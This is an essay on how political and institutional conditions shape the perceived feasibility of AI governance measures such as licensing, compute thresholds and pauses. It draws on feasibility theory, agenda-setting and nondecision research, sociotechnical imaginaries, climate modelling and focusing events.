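# How the political and institutional climate shapes which AI governance measures seem feasible

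## What it means to call an AI governance measure feasible

AI governance means steering how people build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, treaties, company policies and the institutions that carry them out. Anyone who proposes a measure has to defend it as both desirable and feasible, and in practical settings most of the argument is often about feasibility, as the political theorist Hamlin observes in *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017). At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman supported government licensing of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), and senators of both parties backed a federal agency for AI, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In June 2026, however, President Donald Trump signed an executive order stating that its provisions on frontier models do not authorise any mandatory licensing, as reported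 in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

The idea of a licence was much the same on both dates. It may have become harder to carry out, less likely to happen, or only less respectable to suggest, and people call all of these "infeasible".

### The measures, and who judges them

Under licensing, a developer needs the government's permission before it trains or releases a model. In 2023, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman proposed a US or global agency to license the most powerful systems (PBS, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023). Two years later, he told senators that prior approval would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew, 2025).

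A transparency law requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but they don't need permission to build or release anything. In an audit, someone from outside the company examines its models and safety practices. Real proposals combine these measures. In October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill that would require published safety plans, incident reports and regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the verdict (Reuters, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico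 reports*).

Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. Limits on computing power target these inputs, which officials can count more easily than they can measure danger. A law may cap the computation or impose other duties once it reaches a threshold. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 generally sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. The head of a new department would adjust the figure every year.

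The same bill includes a slowdown, which is any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier AI development. This one is a pause, or temporary halt. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would stop advanced development until a new regulator is running and has set its rules, and would permanently ban any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Sanders and Casar also want the United States to seek international agreements to the same end. Treaties are the last of the recurring measures, and they bind states to one another so that none loses ground by holding back alone. The 2023 hearing already included calls for a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

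People who judge AI governance measures want to know different things. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, compared the text of Anthropic's draft with a competing House bill and called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Officials can write their judgement into the rules. An unnamed source told Axios that the White House adviser David Sacks and Ryan Baasch, an economic official there, had pushed for the sentence against licensing. Funders often judge a proposal earliest, because they decide whether anyone gets paid to develop it before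 there is a bill to vote on.

### An agent, an action, an outcome and a context

Philosophers began to study feasibility in earnest only recently. Most later writers start from *Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012), which treats feasibility as a relation. An outcome is feasible when a particular agent can bring it about by some action in a particular context. A claim that omits any of these has no definite truth value until someone supplies the missing part.

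"Licensing is feasible" doesn't specify who would act, what outcome they would achieve, or under what conditions. The actor might be the US Congress, the action a statute that funds an agency, the outcome that nobody trains a frontier model without passing a test for dangerous capabilities, and the conditions the Congress, courts and foreign rivals of late 2026. The answer may change if the actor is California instead of Congress, or if the outcome narrows from "no untested frontier model exists" to "no company sells one in the United States".

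*Understanding Political Feasibility* (Lawford-Smith, 2012) uses the example of a vineyard whose grapes will soon go bad to explain why feasibility depends on the agent. A nearby fruit-pickers' union makes it feasible to harvest the grapes, because the union can decide as a group and coordinate its members. A lone picker cannot do it. Scattered individuals who could pick the grapes if they all agreed, but who have no way of deciding together, do not count as an agent. Humanity also has no procedure for deciding, so a claim such as "humanity could simply stop building these systems" needs restating in terms of an agent that does, such as a legislature, a company board, or a pair of governments with a treaty.

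Gilabert and Lawford-Smith then set two tests, which Hamlin quotes in full. Under the yes-or-no test, it is feasible for X to bring about O in Z only if X's action is compatible with every hard constraint. Under the test of degree, it is more feasible for X to bring about one outcome than for Y to bring about another when, given the soft constraints, X is more likely to succeed if X tries than Y is if Y tries.

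Hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of physics, hold always and everywhere. Lawford-Smith gives the example of a theory that would have every citizen receive more than the average national income, which is logically impossible. A rule that every AI developer must score above the industry average on a safety test would be impossible for the same reason. Soft constraints make success less likely but not impossible. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, lists economic, institutional and cultural circumstances, along with other people's motivation, and holds that agents can overcome all of them, even if not quickly. Most objections to AI governance measures concern soft constraints, such as missing votes, a hostile administration, a small budget or a competitor who will not slow down.

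Feasibility depends on the time frame because soft constraints can change. Lawford-Smith cannot speak Portuguese now, but she could learn it by taking a class. Similarly, a government with no AI inspectors cannot inspect a laboratory this month, but it can hire and train inspectors so that it can do so later. Lawford-Smith also points out that someone living a few centuries ago might have asked whether abolishing slavery was feasible, and we now know that it was. Such cases show that people can overcome even severe soft constraints, but they don't show how often this happens, because reforms that people tried and never achieved come to mind less readily.

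The philosopher David Wiens objects to the division between hard and soft constraints. Money, skill and political effort are finite, he argues, so supposedly soft constraints have hard limits behind them, and goals that are each achievable alone may not be achievable together. Hamlin similarly argues that actions have to be "co-feasible". An agency with forty competent evaluators might be able to audit every large developer or review every licence application, but not both. Silva answers that some limits on money and institutions are hard and others soft, and that one can assess measures singly first and then in combination. That seems right, but AI governance budgets have to cover several measures at once, and assessing each measure separately will tend to make the full list look more feasible than it is.

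Whether a measure is feasible also depends on whose action is being considered. On this account, other people's unwillingness constrains an agent, but the agent's own unwillingness does not. If a single senator wants licensing, the opposition of ninety-nine colleagues is a soft but severe constraint. For the Senate as a whole, that opposition is its own unwillingness to act, so it doesn't make licensing less feasible. Two people can therefore look at the same vote count and disagree about feasibility without either being mistaken, if one is considering what the senator can do and the other what the Senate can do.

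### "It will not happen" and "it could not be done"

The definition includes the words "given that X tries" so that an action does not count as infeasible merely because people are unwilling to do it. *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (Carey, 2025) discusses the standard example, which comes from the philosopher David Estlund. You could easily dance like a chicken in front of your boss, but you almost certainly never will. If feasibility were simply likelihood, the dance would count as infeasible, and so would any duty that people could easily perform but would rather not. Estlund instead asks whether the person would tend to succeed if they tried and did not give up. This test also sensibly excludes success by luck, since a blindfolded player may hit the bullseye but would not tend to, however hard they tried.

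Conditional feasibility is the term for this second quantity: the probability of O given that X tries, in context Z. The plain probability of O is something else, and simple arithmetic connects them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a legislature has a 10% chance of making a serious attempt at some measure, that a serious attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding, and that without one the measure never comes about. Then

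P(O) = P(try) × P(O given try) + P(no try) × P(O given no try)

P(O) = 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.04

The measure has a 4% chance of happening, so a forecaster who says "it will not happen" is very probably right. But the forecast doesn't support the claim that "it could not be done", which is about the 40%.

Another measure might have an 80% chance of a serious attempt and a 5% chance of success after one, which also comes to 4%. The two measures have the same forecast but need different work. Hardly anyone will take up the measure with a 10% chance of an attempt and a 40% chance of success, and raising the chance of an attempt to 50% would raise the chance of the outcome to 20%. People are already willing to attempt the other measure, and even a certain attempt would bring its total only to 5%, so its supporters would do better to redesign it.

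Cappelletti gives an example of the plain kind of judgement when he writes that the Sanders–Casar bill "faces long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. He is judging whether the bill can get enough votes, not whether the new department could tell a safe model from a dangerous one if Congress created it.

The conditional measure also has weaknesses. "Trying" is vague, as Hamlin complains. Sanders and Casar tried in the sense that they wrote and introduced bills, which went to committee, but that doesn't mean Congress tried. Unless forecasters state what would count as a serious attempt, such as a floor vote or a funded agency, two estimates of conditional feasibility may be about different events.

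A feasibility estimate also has to specify the context. If Congress ever seriously attempts licensing, it will probably do so after something, such as an accident or an election, that also makes success easier. So an estimate of 40% could mean the chance of success in the situations where Congress tries, or the chance if Congress tried tomorrow with everything else as it is. The first chance will usually be higher. The definition includes Z so that people have to say which one they mean.

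The plain probability is still worth discussing. Carey argues that people use judgements of feasibility to decide what is worth deliberating about, predict events, compare options and assign blame, and he thinks attempts to reduce these judgements to a single function fail. A company planning for next year's regulations needs the 4%. A funder deciding whether to back an unpopular measure needs both factors. A critic who blames legislators for inaction needs the 40%, because legislators don't deserve blame for not attempting something that would have failed anyway. Problems arise when people use a number computed for one of these purposes for another.

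### Technical and political feasibility

People also often confuse technical feasibility with political feasibility. A measure is technically feasible if people could carry it out with available knowledge and tools, assuming everyone concerned agreed to it. It is politically feasible if it could be adopted and kept in force given existing actors and institutions.

In *On the notion of political feasibility*, Majone (1975) noted that analysts can specify technical or economic feasibility by naming the constraints, but use "political feasibility" much less precisely. Half a century later, Erman finds in *What is Political About Political Feasibility?* that some writers still use the term for all practical constraints together, while others use it for one constraint among several, alongside economic or psychological ones.

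Technical feasibility depends on what people know at the time, so a measure can be technically infeasible even when no hard constraint rules it out. Hamlin's example is space flight, which the laws of physics permitted in 1900 but which nobody then knew how to achieve. A treaty on AI chips would be in the same position if its signatories had no reliable way to check one another's data centres, and the remedy would be research.

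Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order with the clause against licensing, shows how a measure could become more technically feasible while remaining politically infeasible. It directs federal agencies to build a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of advanced models, and it sets up a voluntary review in which the government gets 30 days to examine a new system before wider release. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes this as an expansion of oversight that stops short of formal licensing. A licensing office would need similar tests. If the agencies make them work, they will have removed part of the technical objection to licensing for cyber risks, under an administration that rejects licensing on principle. The government would still lack the power to compel developers to participate, and the Research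 Service notes that the scheme may have gaps if major developers decline.

The Sanders–Casar bill has drawn doubts of both kinds. The political doubt is that it is unlikely to pass Congress. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* raises the other, which is that regulators enforcing a ban on superintelligence would have to determine when improvements across a broad range of abilities add up to something unacceptable. That would be just as hard if Congress supported the bill.

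In conversation, people tend to confuse political and technical feasibility. Someone says that licensing is infeasible, meaning that it lacks the votes, and a listener takes this to mean that it cannot work. Once that claim has been repeated a few times, work on the tests a licensing office would use looks like a waste of effort, though nobody has offered a technical argument. People also make the opposite mistake. An engineer shows that chips can be counted and concludes that a cap on computing power is "only" a matter of political will, as if that were easy to get. When someone calls a measure infeasible, it helps to ask which constraint they mean and what would have to change for them to consider it feasible.

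### Institutional climate

Political feasibility varies with conditions outside any single proposal. *Institutional climate* is a name for these conditions taken together: the governments in office, official priorities, rules, funding, competition and accepted opinion at the time people judge a proposal. It makes up most of Z in the notation above.

The parts can be seen separately in the United States in 2026. A change of government can quickly alter a measure's prospects. After the November midterm elections gave Democrats a majority in Congress, permits for training advanced AI came back into discussion, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. Priorities can also shift less visibly. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as building human values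 into systems, towards AI security, such as protecting systems from attack. Proposals that fit under AI security have an easier start.

How much a new measure has to add depends on the rules already in force, which can be revoked, as President Biden's 2023 order on AI was in January 2025. Funding determines whether a measure has staff to carry it out. Trump's order relies on existing appropriations, and the Treasury had made no specific request for money for the information clearinghouse the order tells it to set up. Competition includes rivalry between companies and between states. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S* (Goldman, 2025) describes Altman's 2025 hearing as entirely about winning the race with China. Accepted opinion is the hardest part to identify, but it shows in what officials can assert without argument. For example, the White House's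 *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by stating that Americans "refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, calls these conditions "governance parameters", meaning features of the world that help determine when an intervention is likely to be viable. They include the existing regulatory landscape, the barriers to effective governance and stakeholders' perceptions of AI. A measure's *perceived feasibility* is what people believe about whether it could be adopted and made to work, and they may be wrong. The political and institutional climate affects a measure's actual chances, through votes and budgets, as well as people's beliefs about those chances. The two may shift by different amounts or even in opposite directions.

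### The Overton window

The most familiar image for accepted opinion is the Overton window, the range of policies a politician can recommend at a given time without seeming too extreme. Joseph Overton, a senior vice president of the Mackinac Center, a think tank in Michigan, developed it in the mid-1990s to answer prospective donors who asked why they should fund an organisation with no power to change anything rather than a candidate. Overton replied that politicians can act only within a narrow set of ideas, which he called "the window of political possibilities", and that a think tank can try to move that window. His colleague Joseph Lehman developed the idea after Overton's death and named it after him.

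Lehman argues that lawmakers detect where the Overton window is and adapt to it rather than shifting it themselves. Later writers added a scale on which an idea moves from unthinkable to radical, acceptable, sensible, popular and finally policy. The Mackinac Center illustrates this movement with drunk-driving laws. Campaigners pressed for tough penalties for decades, all 50 states now have them, and a politician who proposed weakening them would be very unpopular.

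The Overton window is a useful description, and it fits AI licensing well enough, since senators of both parties could speak in favor of a licensing agency in 2023 without visible political damage. But it measures acceptability, which is only one of the things people mean by feasibility. A policy can stay inside the window for years without passing, while one far outside it may be technically simple. The window may also reflect a mistaken impression of what the public would accept, because politicians go by what is popular "or at least their sense of it", as the Mackinac Center puts it.

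The Overton window can't explain why politicians are willing to recommend a policy, because observers locate the window by watching which policies politicians are willing to recommend. Saying that drunk-driving laws passed because the window shifted only redescribes what happened. An explanation has to come from the campaign for those laws, including who ran it, what they told legislators, and why it took decades.

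## Sociological accounts of why some proposals seem possible

By the time a politician weighs a proposal, other people have usually discarded most of the alternatives. Scholars disagree about who discards them and why. The political scientist John Kingdon pointed to policy specialists, who drop ideas they expect to fail. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed to powerful groups, whose reputation alone can keep people from voicing a complaint. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim studied the vision of a good technological future that a nation's institutions share. Climate policy researchers have studied the expert bodies that work out which options are credible.

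These accounts all concern the stages before a measure is implemented. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) separates these stages from implementation and argues that researchers have studied the gap between adopted policies and their results at length but given too little attention to how policies come to be adopted.

### Kingdon's three streams

Over four years in the late 1970s, Kingdon held 247 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy in Washington, and he traced 23 cases in which an idea advanced or stalled. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) deals with policymaking under ambiguity. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe ambiguity as a situation with more than one way of thinking about the same problem.

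Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams. In the problem stream, people argue that a condition deserves the government's attention, citing a statistic or a focusing event such as a plane crash. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, congressional offices, universities and interest groups draft solutions and criticise one another's. The politics stream, according to training material from the health-research organisation Cochrane, consists of swings in the national mood, changes in the balance of organised forces, and events within government.

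The streams run more or less separately, so a solution can exist for years before anyone in office has a use for it. Prepaid medical groups, which charge their members a fixed fee instead of billing for each treatment, had operated in the United States for decades when the Nixon administration sought a way to hold down health spending in 1970. Paul Ellwood, a physician from Minnesota, offered officials the idea under a new name, the health maintenance organisation, and Nixon endorsed it the following year. Kingdon called such an opportunity a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political situation coincide. Someone still has to join the three together, and most windows close before anyone can do so, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016).

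The filter lies in the policy stream. Ideas circulate there in what Kingdon called a "policy primeval soup", and specialists spend years on "softening", in which they adapt a proposal and get colleagues used to it. Kingdon found that a proposal needs to meet five criteria to survive this:

- Technical feasibility: specialists have to believe that the thing would work, and that somebody has thought through how to administer it.
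- Fit with the specialists' own values, including their views on how large a role government should play.
- Tolerable cost.
- Anticipated public acquiescence: specialists ask whether the public would put up with the measure.
- A reasonable chance that elected politicians would be receptive.

Only one of the five concerns what the previous section called technical feasibility. The last two are specialists' guesses about how other people will react. A congressional aide who expects every senator to reject a scheme doesn't write a memo proposing it, so the senators never consider it.

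An aide who is too optimistic about what senators will accept finds out when they say no, but an aide who is too pessimistic never puts the proposal to them, so the mistake can last for the aide's whole career. Excessive pessimism is therefore harder to correct than excessive optimism, and a community of specialists could misjudge politicians for years without meeting any evidence against its view. Kingdon did not measure how often this happens, and his interviews about live issues were poorly suited to doing so because they turned up the ideas that people remembered working on.

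His evidence also comes from one level of one government. Cairney and Zahariadis note that he separated the streams partly because the American system divides responsibilities: the President raises problems and the bureaucracy produces a range of solutions. In a parliamentary system, where the same ministers may do both, politicians could be more closely involved in filtering proposals. In an autocracy, the government may be able to suppress news of a problem altogether.

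Applied to AI, Kingdon's account predicts that the measures passed after a sudden political change will be ones that specialists have already drafted and trimmed to what they thought politicians would accept. It also predicts a struggle over what sort of problem AI is, because the answer determines which drafts look relevant. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) note in *Between Niti and Nyaya* that people already describe AI in competing ways, as a productivity tool, as infrastructure for public services and as a security risk.

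Gaikwad and colleagues' study gives some evidence of anticipation, although it draws on planning theory and not on Kingdon. They interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, five before and four after the state released its AI roadmap in July 2026, and read 49 governance documents from 19 states. Council members said they made decisions with the knowledge, staff and time they had. Gaikwad and colleagues interpret this using theorists including Bish Sanyal, who describes planning as the anticipation of institutional resistance, and Herbert Simon, whose work explains why institutions settle for arrangements they can staff.

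North Carolina requires the state's AI systems to be identified, but its AI-specific procedures for residents to challenge a decision or have it corrected are still advisory. This order is consistent with planners first proposing what their agencies could manage. But the state has also assigned responsibility and set dates for the missing protections, so it may simply be introducing the measures in sequence. Nine interviews in one state can't establish which explanation is right.

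### Issues that never reach a decision

Kingdon's specialists are free to propose what they like but choose not to, whereas Bachrach and Baratz were interested in people who have a complaint and good reason to keep quiet about it. They were writing against the pluralists, political scientists who studied power by looking at recorded decisions. The best-known pluralist, Robert Dahl, had examined disputes in New Haven, Connecticut, to see whose preferences won. On that view, the powerful person is the one who prevails when a decision is made (*Lukes on power*, 2010). Bachrach and Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that a group also has power to the extent that it creates or reinforces barriers to the public airing of conflicts, whether or not it means to.

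A year later, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) gave a more exact definition in *Decisions and Nondecisions*: a nondecision-making situation exists when dominant values, accepted rules, existing power relations and the instruments of force, alone or together, prevent a grievance from growing into an issue that calls for a decision. They distinguished this from deciding not to act. When a committee votes down a bill, it makes a decision that anyone can look up, whereas a nondecision leaves no bill to vote on.

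Bachrach and Baratz take their example from a study of a small American town under the pseudonym Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances but said nothing, because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled everything by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders came from the professions. Nobody had threatened them or ruled against them, but Bachrach and Baratz argue that the administrators had read the situation correctly, since the town's leaders could and often did act against people in their position.

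Bachrach and Baratz also warn against judging power by a record of success. If a President sends Congress only the bills that a majority will like, Congress will pass them all, but this is very weak evidence of the President's power over Congress. The same caution applies to judging an advocacy group by the share of its proposals that become law, because a group can reach 100% by proposing only measures that nobody opposes.

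The best-known attempt to test the idea is Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes retells in detail in *Power* (1974). Crenson wanted to know why some American cities took up air pollution so much later than others. He first showed that differences in pollution or social make-up could not fully explain the delay. Then he compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, while Gary did not act until 1962.

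US Steel had built Gary, and the city's prosperity depended on it. East Chicago had several steel companies and, in 1949, no strong party organisation, whereas Gary's party organisation was strong. Crenson concluded that US Steel's reputation was enough to keep pollution from becoming an issue in Gary for years, although the company seldom intervened in the city's deliberations. When the threat of state or federal action finally forced officials to act, they still shaped the ordinance around what they thought the company would accept. One campaigner remembered executives who would agree that pollution was terrible and then do nothing either way. He thought an open fight would have helped.

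Two cities that differ in both their industry and their party politics can't show which difference mattered, so Crenson turned to interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution tended not to gain ground as an issue where industry was reputed to be powerful, or where industry stayed silent about it. Strong party organisations generally held the issue back too, because party machines trade in specific favours, which clean air doesn't provide. Where industry was thought powerful, however, a strong party improved the issue's chances, since the party could use it to bargain for industry's support. Crenson also found that cities preoccupied with business and industrial development tended to ignore dirty air.

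The pluralists had a serious objection to all this. Nelson Polsby pointed out that for every event there are infinitely many things that did not happen, and an outside observer who picks some of them as important may only be listing personal preferences. He would accept as evidence outcomes that a significant number of people in the community wanted but did not get. Raymond Wolfinger added that when people don't act as a theory says they would if left alone, we cannot tell whether somebody exercised power over them or the theory is wrong.

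Lukes answers that an exercise of power can be hard to prove and still have taken place. Proving it, he says, requires grounds for believing that people would otherwise have acted differently, and a mechanism that stopped them. Crenson supplies both. His comparison with East Chicago and the other cities suggests what people in Gary might have done under a weaker company, and the company's reputation is the mechanism. The first requirement is easier to meet because hardly anyone wants to breathe poisonous air. Lukes concedes that this assumes clean air would not have cost people their jobs, a large assumption in a steel town. If residents preferred the smoke because they feared for their jobs, their silence was partly a choice.

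The comparison is a fair answer to Polsby but only a partial one to Wolfinger, because leaders may think a company is powerful precisely where nobody has challenged it. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) makes a different objection, that Bachrach and Baratz fail to separate nondecisions that somebody brings about by covert control from those that result from a general bias in the system. These require different evidence, since a researcher might find a letter or a witness in a case of covert control but would need comparisons like Crenson's to detect a bias.

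For AI, this account predicts delay wherever a measure would concentrate costs on a few firms that a government depends on and spread the benefits thinly over everyone else, even if the firms do no lobbying. To test this, a researcher would have to compare jurisdictions that have similar exposure to AI but depend on AI companies to different degrees. That is harder than Crenson's task because he could compare levels of air pollution, while there is no agreed measure of AI risk for holding the problem constant.

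### National pictures of a technological future

Officials may also pass over a measure, even when they fear no one, because it doesn't fit their idea of what the country is trying to become. Jasanoff and Kim call such ideas sociotechnical imaginaries. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, a research proposal by Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling to compare the United States, South Korea and Germany, defines them as "imagined forms of social life and social order" that centre on innovative scientific or technological projects. Institutions filter proposals through their view of what a technology is for. Officials who share that view don't experience it as a constraint, and they may see a proposal outside it as irrelevant.

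*Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) developed the concept by comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might run away and needed "containment". In South Korea the dominant idea was "atoms for development": the state imported nuclear technology and built it into its own scientific and political practices to promote national growth. Jasanoff and Kim argue that these ideas underlay the two countries' very different responses to the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and to the anti-nuclear movement. An accident called into question the American state's claim to have the technology contained, while abandoning reactors in South Korea would have meant giving up part of a plan for development.

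South Korea opened its first commercial reactor in 1978 and kept building, while American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s and did not resume for about three decades. But the United States also had rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand, and South Korea had an authoritarian government until 1987, after both accidents. Sovacool's analysis of Japan and South Korea lists six conditions that supported nuclear expansion. Two of them, campaigns that linked technology to national revival and the influence of technocratic ideology, are close to what Jasanoff and Kim describe. The other four are strong state involvement in the economy, centralised energy planning, the subordination of challenges to political authority, and low civic activism. These could have sustained the nuclear programme regardless of how people imagined nuclear power.

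Not everyone in a nation shares its dominant imaginary. *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries* examines Buan, a rural town in south-western Korea where the government tried to place a nuclear waste repository between 2003 and 2005. The study compares the accounts of nuclear experts, environmental activists and residents on both sides, and finds that local people's visions of the future stayed marginal in nuclear policy. Even so, the residents who resisted stopped the repository. A dominant imaginary can therefore shape a national programme without ensuring that a particular facility gets built, which suggests that it influences which options officials consider more than what they can impose.

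In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach applied the concept to AI by comparing the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and massively disruptive, and all four appealed to international competition, but they differed markedly on what AI should do for the country. If Jasanoff and Kim are right, measures that steer AI towards a national purpose should seem possible in all four countries, though the kind of steering should vary, and measures that treat AI's arrival as optional should seem strange in all four. The evidence comes from strategy documents, however, which governments write partly for show, and officials may privately hold views they would never put in them.

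### Carbon removal and the 1.5°C target

Expert bodies can also change what seems possible by giving officials a worked-out route to a goal. Political scientists use the term epistemic community for a network of professionals recognised as authorities on a policy question. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) apply the term to AI safety researchers. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream*, fit these communities into Kingdon's scheme. In their account, epistemic communities define problems, "instrument constituencies" develop and promote particular policy tools, and advocacy coalitions compete to get their preferred option adopted.

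Climate policy is the most debated case. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold global warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. They then invited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, to report on the 1.5°C limit. Researchers had published few studies of how the world might meet that limit, so experts had to work out what meeting it would involve after politicians had already adopted it as a goal.

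Much of the answer came from integrated assessment models, which are computer models that combine simplified versions of the economy, the energy system, land use and the climate. Typically a modeller sets a limit on warming and the program searches for the cheapest way to stay within it. In simplified form, it minimises

Σ Cₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ, subject to Σ (Eₜ − Rₜ) ≤ B

where Cₜ is the cost in year t, r the discount rate, Eₜ the carbon dioxide emitted, Rₜ the carbon dioxide removed from the air, and B the total that the temperature limit allows. If no combination satisfies the limit, modellers call the scenario infeasible.

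Including R allows emissions to exceed the budget for a time, provided that somebody removes the excess later, and discounting makes that later removal look cheap. In an invented example, removing a tonne will cost $200 in sixty years. At a discount rate of 5%, the model counts that as 200 / 1.05⁶⁰, or about $11 today, so it delays any cut in emissions that costs more than $11 a tonne now, as far as its other limits allow. Modellers relied most on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, a removal method that hardly anyone had used at scale. Operators burn plants for energy and bury the carbon dioxide.

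In the IPCC's 2018 *Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5°C*, every pathway that kept warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot used carbon removal, between 100 and 1,000 billion tonnes over the century. That is about two to twenty-four years of the world's emissions at the 2018 rate.

Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters had already objected to this reliance on carbon removal in *The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016). They called it a high-stakes gamble, since a world that counted on removal and didn't get it would be stuck with the warming. In *The Politics of Anticipation* (2018), Silke Beck and Martin Mahony argued more sociologically that pathways have "world-making" power. In their view, once an authoritative body has published a pathway that depends on carbon removal, governments and investors can treat removal as a normal part of climate policy, and a speculative technology becomes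 respectable without debate.

Defenders of the modelling reply that a pathway only describes what would follow from certain assumptions. In a 2014 article, Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on mitigation, and Jan Minx compared the experts to mapmakers and the politicians to navigators. On this view, including a pathway does not mean recommending it. The 2018 report also included a pathway with very low energy demand that removed carbon using forests and land, without bioenergy with carbon capture, so readers could see that the choice was open. The report did not give a single answer to whether 1.5°C was feasible.

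Both sides are right about something, and they disagree partly about what "feasibility" means. A modeller who finds a path shows that it is technically feasible in a sense, given the assumptions about costs and technologies, but not that any government could get it adopted. The 2018 report defined feasibility as "the capacity of a system as a whole to achieve a specific outcome", which leaves out the agent that Gilabert and Lawford-Smith would ask for. A reader who wants to know whether any particular agent could achieve the outcome can easily take the existence of a path to mean that one could.

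It is harder to establish whether the modelling changed what governments did. Many adopted net-zero targets in the years after the report, and these usually allow for some carbon removal. But other events may also explain the targets: governments had already signed the Paris Agreement, renewable energy was getting cheaper, and large youth protests began at about the same time. Removal by methods other than forestry and land use has remained tiny. The case is good evidence that expert work can make an option respectable, but much weaker evidence that this leads to deployment.

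If the account holds for AI, measures that experts can specify in detail will come to seem more realistic than those they have left vague, even if the political obstacles are the same. Options that the experts' methods represent poorly will stop being considered. AI has no equivalent of the integrated assessment models. Its closest counterpart to the IPCC is the *International AI Safety Report*, which reviews evidence but does not compute pathways to an agreed target. As Gaikwad and colleagues recount, the report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A government can cite this dilemma as a reason to act or to wait, so it would probably shift opinion about particular measures less than a published pathway would.

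### Where the accounts part ways

These explanations are usually compatible, and a single proposal could face all the obstacles they describe. They differ on what would have to change for a neglected measure to be seriously considered.

Suppose that the same AI accident affected several countries, and that specialists in each had similar bills ready. Kingdon would expect each country's response to depend on whether its politics happened to be favourable that month. Jasanoff and Kim would expect lasting national differences, because each government would interpret the accident according to what it already thought AI was for. A change of government is also a useful test of the two accounts. Kingdon counts it among the events that open policy windows, but Jasanoff and Kim would expect it to matter much less if the outgoing and incoming parties share a view of the technology.

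In Kingdon's politics stream, organised forces push for and against a measure, so a company's public opposition counts against the measure. Crenson's evidence suggests that opposition can help an issue that has not yet surfaced. The campaigner in Gary wanted US Steel to fight because a fight would have given people something to take sides on. If Crenson is right, open opposition from a leading AI company could sometimes help a proposal more than polite agreement followed by inaction.

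The accounts also differ on whether better information would help. If specialists have dropped a measure because they underestimate its support, as can happen under pluralistic ignorance, when most people are wrong about what others think, a good opinion poll could revive it. If they have dropped it because nobody knows how to carry it out, they need a workable design, and the climate case suggests that an authoritative one can change a proposal's standing quite quickly. Neither would have helped the school officials in Springdale much, because they already understood their town well enough but lacked protection from the people who ran it.

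## How elections, summits and incidents changed the climate from 2022 to 2026

### Focusing events

A disaster may lead to a new law within months, or people may lose interest. *After Disaster*, by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain the difference. Birkland calls them focusing events and defines the term narrowly. The event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, the harm falls mainly on one area or group, and policymakers and the public learn of it at practically the same time. Officials therefore have no chance to prepare an explanation, or to conceal the event, before anyone asks about it.

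The policy response to a disaster depends on more than the number of deaths. In his lecture slides, Birkland treats attention after a disaster as a function of damage and deaths, scope, press coverage, how many people speak up, and what they say about policy. He found only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that influenced state policy as much as the other disasters he showed. Hurricanes do plenty of damage, but seismologists and structural engineers have pressed for action on earthquakes, and they already had building standards to recommend when one struck. The Exxon Valdez oil spill is a similar case. Congress had argued about spill liability since the 1970s without agreeing on a comprehensive law. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

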